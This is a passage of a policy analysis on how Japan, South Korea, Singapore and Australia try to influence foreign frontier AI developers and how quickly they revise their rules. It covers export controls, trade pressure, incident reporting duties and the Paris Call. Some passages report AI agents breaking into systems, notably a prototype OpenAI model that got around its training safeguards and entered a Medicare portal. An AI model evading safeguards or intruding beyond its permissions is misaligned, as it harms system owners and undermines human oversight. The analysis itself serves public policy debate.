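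A government would apply this pressure through export licences, as Japan has done. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, though it gave security as its reason. It eased those controls in 2023, the same year it began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in line with American controls on China. Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have used export controls to demand safer AI.

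South Korea would struggle to direct such controls at one developer, because SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia, Nvidia sells processors to cloud companies, and those companies rent computing power to OpenAI and its competitors. Withholding memory would slow careful developers as well as careless ones, lose South Korea some of its most valuable exports and give Micron new customers. Korean chipmakers themselves looked for other suppliers after Japan's restrictions in 2019.

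It would be more realistic to use this leverage in talks between governments. South Korea could, for instance, promise the United States reliable supplies of memory chips and ask in return for early access to American test results on frontier models, though there is no public sign that it has tried.

### American pressure in the other direction

The United States can retaliate with much more pressure than any of the three countries can exert. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. That November, in a joint statement with the United States, South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers under its digital laws. The subject was still sensitive in November 2026, when another ZDNet Korea headline warned that hasty regulation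 of online platforms could cause trade friction. A frontier safety duty would for now fall almost entirely on American companies, so it could provoke complaints of discrimination even if its terms were neutral.

A 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States places a narrower legal limit on Japan. It stops either country from demanding source code as a condition of selling software, except in specific investigations and inspections. The agreement probably still allows compulsory tests, since testers can usually learn a lot without source code by giving a model tasks and studying what it does. A developer could cite the agreement if Japan asked for deeper access.

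At a September 2026 meeting in North Carolina attended by Japan's economy minister, G20 innovation ministers agreed to limit new AI rules to filling gaps in existing ones, according to Jiji Press's *ＡＩ開発規制を抑制*. A duty to report incidents involving unreleased models would arguably fill such a gap, but the United States could dispute that.

Governments also fear losing access to the models. Japan intends to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in its critical systems, so a developer that withheld a new model would weaken one of the country's main defences. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable.

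A more immediate worry for Singapore is American export controls on chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The American government considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach buyers it wants to exclude, especially in China. Japan and South Korea are not on the list.

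The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* explains that companies headquartered in the United States need no licence for advanced semiconductors if they meet certain reporting requirements. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean operator can, which could make Singapore more dependent on the companies it might want to regulate.

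American officials will decide each licence application separately. They will consider how well the importing country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Neither criterion concerns AI safety laws, but a government that needs a steady supply of licences has good reason to avoid a separate dispute with Washington over American developers.

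The same package gives the United States strong leverage by requiring exporters to obtain a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre. Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore the day after the announcement, but Singapore has no comparable way to get a quick response from OpenAI.

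### Should developers have to give access?

Singapore's ministers have chosen to ask developers for access to their models rather than require it. Teo told parliament on 6 October that this was because access does not necessarily give a complete picture of a model's risks, and because a rigid requirement could lead companies to limit their cooperation.

Her second reason is somewhat persuasive. A developer legally required to give early access could provide the public version of a model the day before its release and refuse to answer questions. Voluntary early access has worked for the British institute, but that institute is large enough to give developers useful information in return, and Singapore has less to offer.

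Her first reason is a weaker argument against compulsion. If officials need more than the model to understand its risks, they could also require the developer's test records and interviews with its staff.

A week later K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said Singapore and many other countries had asked the major companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. He had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, among others. According to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*, he reported "an attitude of cooperation" and said talks were continuing.

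Teo was discussing access to models and Shanmugam was discussing news of incidents, so their positions are compatible. Singapore could keep testing voluntary and make incident reports compulsory. Compulsion is easier to justify for reports because they take a developer little work and officials cannot respond to a break-in they have not heard about. From 2027, New York's new law will also require reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours, as ZDNet Korea notes. A developer that had written such a report could send Singapore a copy with almost no extra work.

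When OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Australia's parliament in October, both supported a legal duty to disclose any data breach that their AI agents cause. They acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify authorities. Their support for such laws weakens the objection that a reporting law would make them less cooperative.

Shanmugam also wanted limits on who can use the most powerful AI tools, which he compared with weapons. Singapore could not impose such limits on an American developer. If the developers or the American government set limits, Singapore would have to persuade them that it was a trusted user, which would make a confrontation over access even riskier.

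### Australia after the Medicare breach

Like the three Asian countries, Australia uses frontier models but has no frontier developer. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around safeguards during training and broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a general inbox that staff checked only once a day.

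The model did not obtain sensitive personal data, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 10 November his government announced a law for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The proposed duties, listed in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), would require companies to secure their systems throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents to the government rapidly. Companies would also have to publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce the law with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI safety institute would carry out the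 evaluations.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One suggestion was a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The offence could cover cases that ordinary hacking laws miss because no employee knew what the model was doing.

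The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a threshold for deciding which models the plan would cover. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models, a problem the Asian institutes have also faced. Piper Alderman also notes that the announcement does not say whether officials could use an incident report against the company that filed it. If they could, companies might reveal as little as possible in their reports, as Teo fears.

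Australia does not obviously have more leverage than South Korea or Japan. Its economy is smaller than Japan's, and it makes no advanced memory chips. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney, which gives the company a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but OpenAI has also planned data centres in South Korea. The clearest difference is that Australia discovered that a frontier developer's model had broken into one of its government websites. Singapore says it knows of no such attack on its agencies.

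### Calls, conventions and meetings

Countries could make demands as a group that none of them could make alone. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Singapore was the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia, as Japan and South Korea did not sign. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian signatory, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Kazakhstan.

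The signatories asked UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems crossed dangerous thresholds. President Stubb of Finland prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (DCNews). Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, told a forum in Singapore that this would be difficult because AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He said AI is not a physical asset that inspectors can easily observe (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

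An agency could track chips because they are physical, but it would need help from the countries that make the memory and materials. South Korea and Japan would therefore have far more influence over the agency than their AI models alone would give them.

Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, proposed a different route that month, a UN framework convention. Countries usually agree on general aims in such a treaty and add detailed duties later. South Korea does not appear to have publicly supported the idea. Even with its support, a treaty would give the three countries little leverage over American developers unless the United States joined.

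The United States has been reluctant to join even smaller schemes. France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, wanted to create a group that would test advanced models and share information on incidents. Its digital minister said the American government would not join a statement with the other six members. A White House official called the French plan vaguely defined, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). The French account implies that Japan, one of the six, was willing to join the statement.

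France then held its own meeting on 9 November. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the declaration on common evaluations that OpenAI, nine other companies and six governments signed. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository and to improve early warnings of serious incidents. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that developers promised to help qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to create ways to shut the models down.

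Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, attended online. She named loss of control as a security challenge, which was not among the examples in the Cabinet's July plan, and said that countries could take different approaches to oversight. Her government then declined to sign the declaration. ASCII.jp reports that the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan should not prejudge any specific approach at this stage. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* wrongly counts Japan among the first supporters.

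Kihara's reason is weak, because the text is voluntary and leaves the details of the evaluations for later. Japan may also have wanted to stay close to the United States, which sent its treasury secretary and did not sign either, but neither government has said so.

ABC Color's list of participating leaders includes nobody from South Korea or Singapore, and neither government was among the first to sign the Paris Call. Singapore's absence is surprising because the Call resembles the September text that Wong had signed seven weeks earlier.

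| | Japan | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | Not a first signatory | Signed | Not a first signatory |
| UN framework convention | No known public support | Proposed exploring one | No known public support |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Attended, declined to sign | Not among the listed leaders or first signatories | Not among the listed leaders or first signatories |

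The Paris Call could still help countries that did not sign it, because if developers publish test results in a standard form, officials in Seoul can read them too. But according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the statement contained what was needed but would never work without regulators to follow it up.

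### What would show that leverage works

The best evidence of leverage would be a case where a developer changed a model, or delayed its release, because one of these governments asked. The government would need to publish when it made the request and what the developer did next. It would also have to rule out other causes, since the developer might have been responding to the EU or California, as xAI may have been in the Grok case.

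Reporting times would be easier to measure. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If a developer told Singapore about a similar incident within a day, without any law requiring it, Shanmugam's request would have had some effect.

If Australia's parliament passes the planned law and Singapore keeps relying on requests, researchers could compare how quickly developers report incidents to each country, how early they provide models for testing, and when they release new products there. Teo's position would look strong if developers gave Singapore earlier access than Australia, or kept new models out of Australia. It would look much weaker if Australia received faster reports and earlier access than Singapore, and got the same products on the same day.

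## How fast the three governments revise their rules

The main promise of agile governance is that a government with little leverage over foreign developers can still change its own rules quickly. Events in 2026 tested that promise. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model good enough at finding and exploiting software weaknesses to alarm ministers. From July, AI companies disclosed a series of break-ins by their own agents, including the one at Hugging Face.

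The three governments responded with two kinds of measures. Some protect domestic systems, for example by telling a bank to fix its software. Others impose duties on developers, such as reporting when one of their models breaks into a system. Most of the quick measures were meant to protect domestic systems.

### Japan: a plan in nine weeks, a bill in 2027

| Date | Step | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
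| April 2026 | Trigger: Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 12 May | First instruction: the prime minister orders cybersecurity measures | Systems at home |
| 19 June | Draft of the second AI Basic Plan | Mainly systems at home |
| By 14 July | Guidance: alerts under Project YATA-Shield | Systems at home |
| 14 July | Plan: the Cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan | Mainly systems at home, with a promise to review the AI Promotion Act |
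| 28 October | A working group starts the review | Developers, if it leads to a law |
| 27 November | Draft of an amendment with penalties | Developers, if parliament passes it |
| 2027 | Binding duty: the government plans to submit a bill | Developers, if parliament passes it |

At an informal meeting of ministers, Prime Minister Takaichi told Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital transformation and cybersecurity, to put together cybersecurity measures as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. Officials were to discuss how to protect critical infrastructure and how to find and fix weaknesses in systems. Jiji mentions no request to Anthropic.

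By July the government had Project YATA-Shield, its package of AI-aided inspections and security alerts. The Cabinet Office plans to start with fields such as finance before extending it to others. The second Basic Plan adds alerts to software vendors and research on AI that finds and repairs faults. If an inspection found a flaw in a database that a ministry had bought, officials could repair the ministry's copy, warn banks that use the same product and tell the vendor. These steps would help against any attacker, but they would not affect what the next AI model can do.

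The Cabinet adopted the plan 63 days after Takaichi's instruction and 203 days after the first plan. A Jiji report in The Nation Thailand linked the early revision to rapid innovation, including Claude Mythos.

The government saved some of that time by keeping consultation short. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in its *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that it had less than a week to comment on the draft, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the guidelines under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act. Such short consultation is a weakness in a system that relies on firms for knowledge that officials lack. Three more weeks would have delayed the Cabinet's decision only until early August.

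The draft and the final plan also differ little in their opening chapters. In the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), Japan's Cabinet Office told organisations to use "high-performance AI" to find weaknesses. The final version refers to "highly capable frontier AI" and adds the unauthorised use of voice recordings to a list of recent problems.

### The review of the AI Promotion Act

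The review moved quickly once it started. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), the working group first met on 28 October, and on 11 November officials showed it a draft with a safety duty, reports to the government, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. Japan had declined to sign the voluntary Paris Call on 9 November.

The group's outline followed on 18 November. *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), from the little-known news site 日本時事新聞, reports the group's admission that some companies had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16. The site quotes the Cabinet Office's papers at length, and its account fits later reports. The outline does not name the companies. X could be one of them, since it failed to answer the Cabinet Office about Grok, though officials may have had other cases in mind.

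On 27 November a government panel presented a fuller draft, which Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) summarises from Japanese and other press reports. The draft covers high-performance AI services that could cause widespread harm. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and tell the government when they detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it.

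If a chatbot gave users working instructions for attacking a power grid, the government would first recommend a correction. If the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government could issue an order. It could penalise the provider for disobeying the order or refusing to supply information, but not for the original failure to block the instructions.

Nikkei reported possible fines of up to 100 million yen (about US$627,000), roughly 30 times the South Korean maximum, but the draft gives no figure. It also does not specify the deadline for reporting incidents or whether officials may inspect a company's premises. The technical details would be in government guidelines, which officials could change without amending the law.

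The draft applies to foreign companies with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. It exempts services that have no intended users and no link to the country. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no public users, so the new duties would probably not have covered it. But the working group included unexpected AI behaviour among the risks it wanted to address, so the final bill could still cover such models.

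Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. 日本時事新聞 reports that at the 11 November meeting, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company offers its AI, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. That limit would exclude most near misses, which officials could learn from before anyone in Japan got hurt.

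By early December the government had a draft but no bill. It planned to hold a public consultation and then introduce a bill in the 2027 ordinary session of parliament. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a headline from 27 November, describes a revision the government intended to make.

### South Korea: a duty already in force, and many proposals

| Date | Step | Whom it affects |
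|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | Binding duty: Article 32 of the AI Basic Act takes effect | Developers, but no model that officials have named |
| Late March | First step in the revision: the science ministry, MSIT, forms a study group | Companies in general |
| April | Trigger: Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 22 June to 3 August | Legislators propose nine amendment bills | Mixed |
| July | Guidance: draft notice on Article 32 | Developers, once final |
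| September | A drafting group starts work | Depends on the text |
| 6 November | Plan: a framework for AI legislation and seven task forces | Mainly ministries and systems at home |
| October to December | MSIT's target for changes to the system | No package apparently published |

South Korea had a developer duty before Mythos Preview appeared, and it had already started revising the law. MSIT's study group has about 50 members in three sections, covering law and scholarship, industry, and civil society. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) reports that some of its leading members joined specialists in a drafting group in September to turn the study group's discussions into legal text. They are also looking at AI agents, physical AI and the bills already before the National Assembly. If members sharply disagree on an article, they may write two versions of it.

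That could help legislators see the choices, but it would also leave the hardest decisions for later.

The nine bills have different aims. According to 안, one bill from ten legislators led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. This proposal is the most likely to apply to a frontier developer, because officials could act without finding that a model had passed the compute threshold. Another bill would make companies set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. A third would require public bodies to check the security of AI before using it.

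Other bills would loosen or clarify the Act. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Another would require developers to embed machine-readable labels and service companies to add visible ones. On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were in committee and two were open for public comment.

The number of bills has become a problem. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에* (2026) reports that legislators and the government introduced 477 bills mentioning AI from the start of the current Assembly in 2024 to 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The presidential AI council sorted 274 of the new bills by purpose and found that only 15, or about 5%, were on AI safety and trust, while 102 were on misuse.

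The council's framework of 6 November tells ministries to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. It also tells them to respond at once when they confirm a risk to life, safety or basic rights and find a clear gap in the law. This rule is reasonable for a faulty medical chatbot, but confirmation might come too late for an engineered pandemic.

The task forces have deadlines, so their progress is easy to check. The task force on cyber resilience has until March 2027 to prepare a way to assess that resilience and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres. The task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to identify ten ways to strengthen the national action plan. As reported, neither assignment includes writing a new duty for developers.

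MSIT had planned to pursue its changes in the fourth quarter. Newspim reported that an amendment advanced in October, but it concerned the sharing of training data. No broader package from the drafting group appears to have followed by early December.

### Singapore: a study without a deadline

| Date | Step | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Trigger: Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 20 May | Guidance: version 1.5 of the framework for AI agents | Companies that use agents |
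| July | The financial regulator, MAS, and banks form a taskforce on frontier AI | Systems at home |
| By 6 October | Guidance: threat intelligence, security advice and stricter requirements for critical systems | Systems at home |
| 6 October | Plan: the government says it is studying stronger safeguards | Mainly high-risk uses |
| 13 October | Request: a minister asks developers for immediate disclosure of incidents | Developers, voluntarily |
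| 18 November | MAS's chairman announces tests of AI agents that make payments | Financial institutions and their customers |
| No date | Binding duty on developers | |

Singapore revised its advice for AI agents 118 days after first publishing it. The new version drew on comments from companies, so Mythos Preview may have had little influence on it. The Cyber Security Agency's work is more clearly connected to the new threats. CNA reports that it shared intelligence on active attacks with operators of critical systems and gave practical advice on securing AI.

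The study that Teo, the digital minister, described on 6 October is more ambitious. It covers stricter testing, independent evidence, deployment controls and oversight for high-risk uses, and the government is considering whether it needs new arrangements for reporting incidents. Officials have not announced when the study will end or which measures would become law.

The next day her colleague Tan Kiat How told parliament that the government was running trials to learn how to use AI agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. He said he would welcome frontier companies taking more responsibility for identifying risks early and putting right any harm. OpenAI had just informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but Singapore's ministers were still asking developers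 to act rather than requiring them to.

The clearest follow-up came in finance, where MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, announced on 18 November that Singapore would test AI agents that make transactions (The Straits Times, *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). A trial might build a condition into a payment so that an agent can release money only after a delivery arrives. Singapore will also look for common ways to establish an agent's identity, what it may do and who is responsible for its mistakes. This takes up some of the work Teo described, but the safeguards cover the agent's use in a bank, not its underlying model.

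### Revision and the pace of AI

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, doubles about every four months. If that pace held, task length would grow by a factor of about 2^(*d*/122) over an interval of *d* days. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical agent that can complete ten-hour tasks at the start of each interval.

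| Interval | Days | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: Takaichi's instruction to the second Basic Plan | 63 | 14 hours |
| Singapore: first framework for AI agents to version 1.5 | 118 | 20 hours |
| Japan: Takaichi's instruction to the first draft of binding duties | 183 | 28 hours |
| Japan: first Basic Plan to the second | 203 | 32 hours |
| South Korea: study group to the end of 2026 | about 275 | 48 hours |
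| Singapore: final MAS guidelines to their first effective date | 365 | 80 hours |
| Japan: Takaichi's instruction to a law passed on 28 May 2027 | 381 | 87 hours |

The last row assumes that parliament passes the amendment exactly two years after it passed the original Act. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives the date the original Act passed. That Act came fully into force three months later.

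These figures are rough. METR, whose tests underlie much of this research, considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and an agent that can work twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The comparison still gives an idea of how much change officials have to anticipate. The Japanese Cabinet revised its plan before the hypothetical agent could complete tasks half again as long, but by the time a new Japanese law passed, the agent could be completing tasks almost nine times as long.

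Soft law is not always faster than legislation. Banks need time to prepare for MAS's guidelines, as they would for a statute, so they have a year before the first provisions take effect. The Japanese amendment could therefore become law before those provisions apply.

How often a rule needs revising also depends on what it requires. Advice on configuring an AI agent may be out of date within months, but a duty to report a break-in within 72 hours would make as much sense for an agent that can work for a week as for one that can work for an hour. The three countries most clearly lack duties like this, which are also the rules least harmed by slow legislation. Officials could put the lasting duty in a statute and keep the technical details in guidelines, as the Japanese draft proposes.

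### Has quick revision worked?

Supporters of agile governance can make a strong case from Japan. The government tried a law without penalties, found that some companies did not cooperate, and drafted stronger powers little more than a year after the Act came fully into force. This is METI's outer loop applied to the state. In June, Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues had called for this kind of revision, with better enforcement and enough money and staff to carry it out.

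Japan is succeeding partly by giving up soft law, but the amendment would also bring it closer to the original design of METI's study group, which included penalties.

The critics are right about the order of events. All three governments quickly produced advice, plans or cyber defences, which they could adopt without confronting an American developer, but none had imposed any new duties on developers by early December. South Korea's existing duty still applied to no known model. Legislative procedure alone cannot explain the delay, since MSIT could clarify Article 32 without going to parliament.

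Australia does not share Japan's doctrine of agile governance. Its government learned of the Medicare breach in September and announced a planned law for frontier developers on 10 November. Japan took about six months after Takaichi's instruction to produce a first draft of binding duties, but it was responding to a general threat, while Australia was responding to an attack on a government website. One case from each country cannot show which system is faster, but the comparison suggests that a serious incident may speed up a government more than a commitment to agile governance does.

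### Decisions due in 2027

Japan's bill is the best test, because the government has said when it intends to submit it. The supporters would have strong evidence if parliament passed the bill in the 2027 session with a firm reporting deadline and a duty that covered incidents during training. Officials would then have to use the law, for example by ordering a developer to hand over its records after a break-in and using them to warn Japanese companies in time.

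A law confined to services with Japanese users would support a more limited conclusion. It could reduce the risk that someone uses a public chatbot to plan an attack, which would improve on guidelines. But a developer could still test a dangerous model internally without disclosing anything to the Japanese government. If the bill failed and the Cabinet responded with a third plan and another round of alerts, the critics' reading would be much more convincing.

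South Korea could act sooner. Its grace period can end after 22 January, and MSIT could then finalise the notice on Article 32, name a model that the article covers and demand the developer's risk assessment. Singapore could take the equivalent step by turning Shanmugam's request for immediate disclosure into a legal duty. Neither step requires better tests of dangerous capabilities than officials already have, so a lack of scientific evidence would be a poor reason to leave both undone through 2027.
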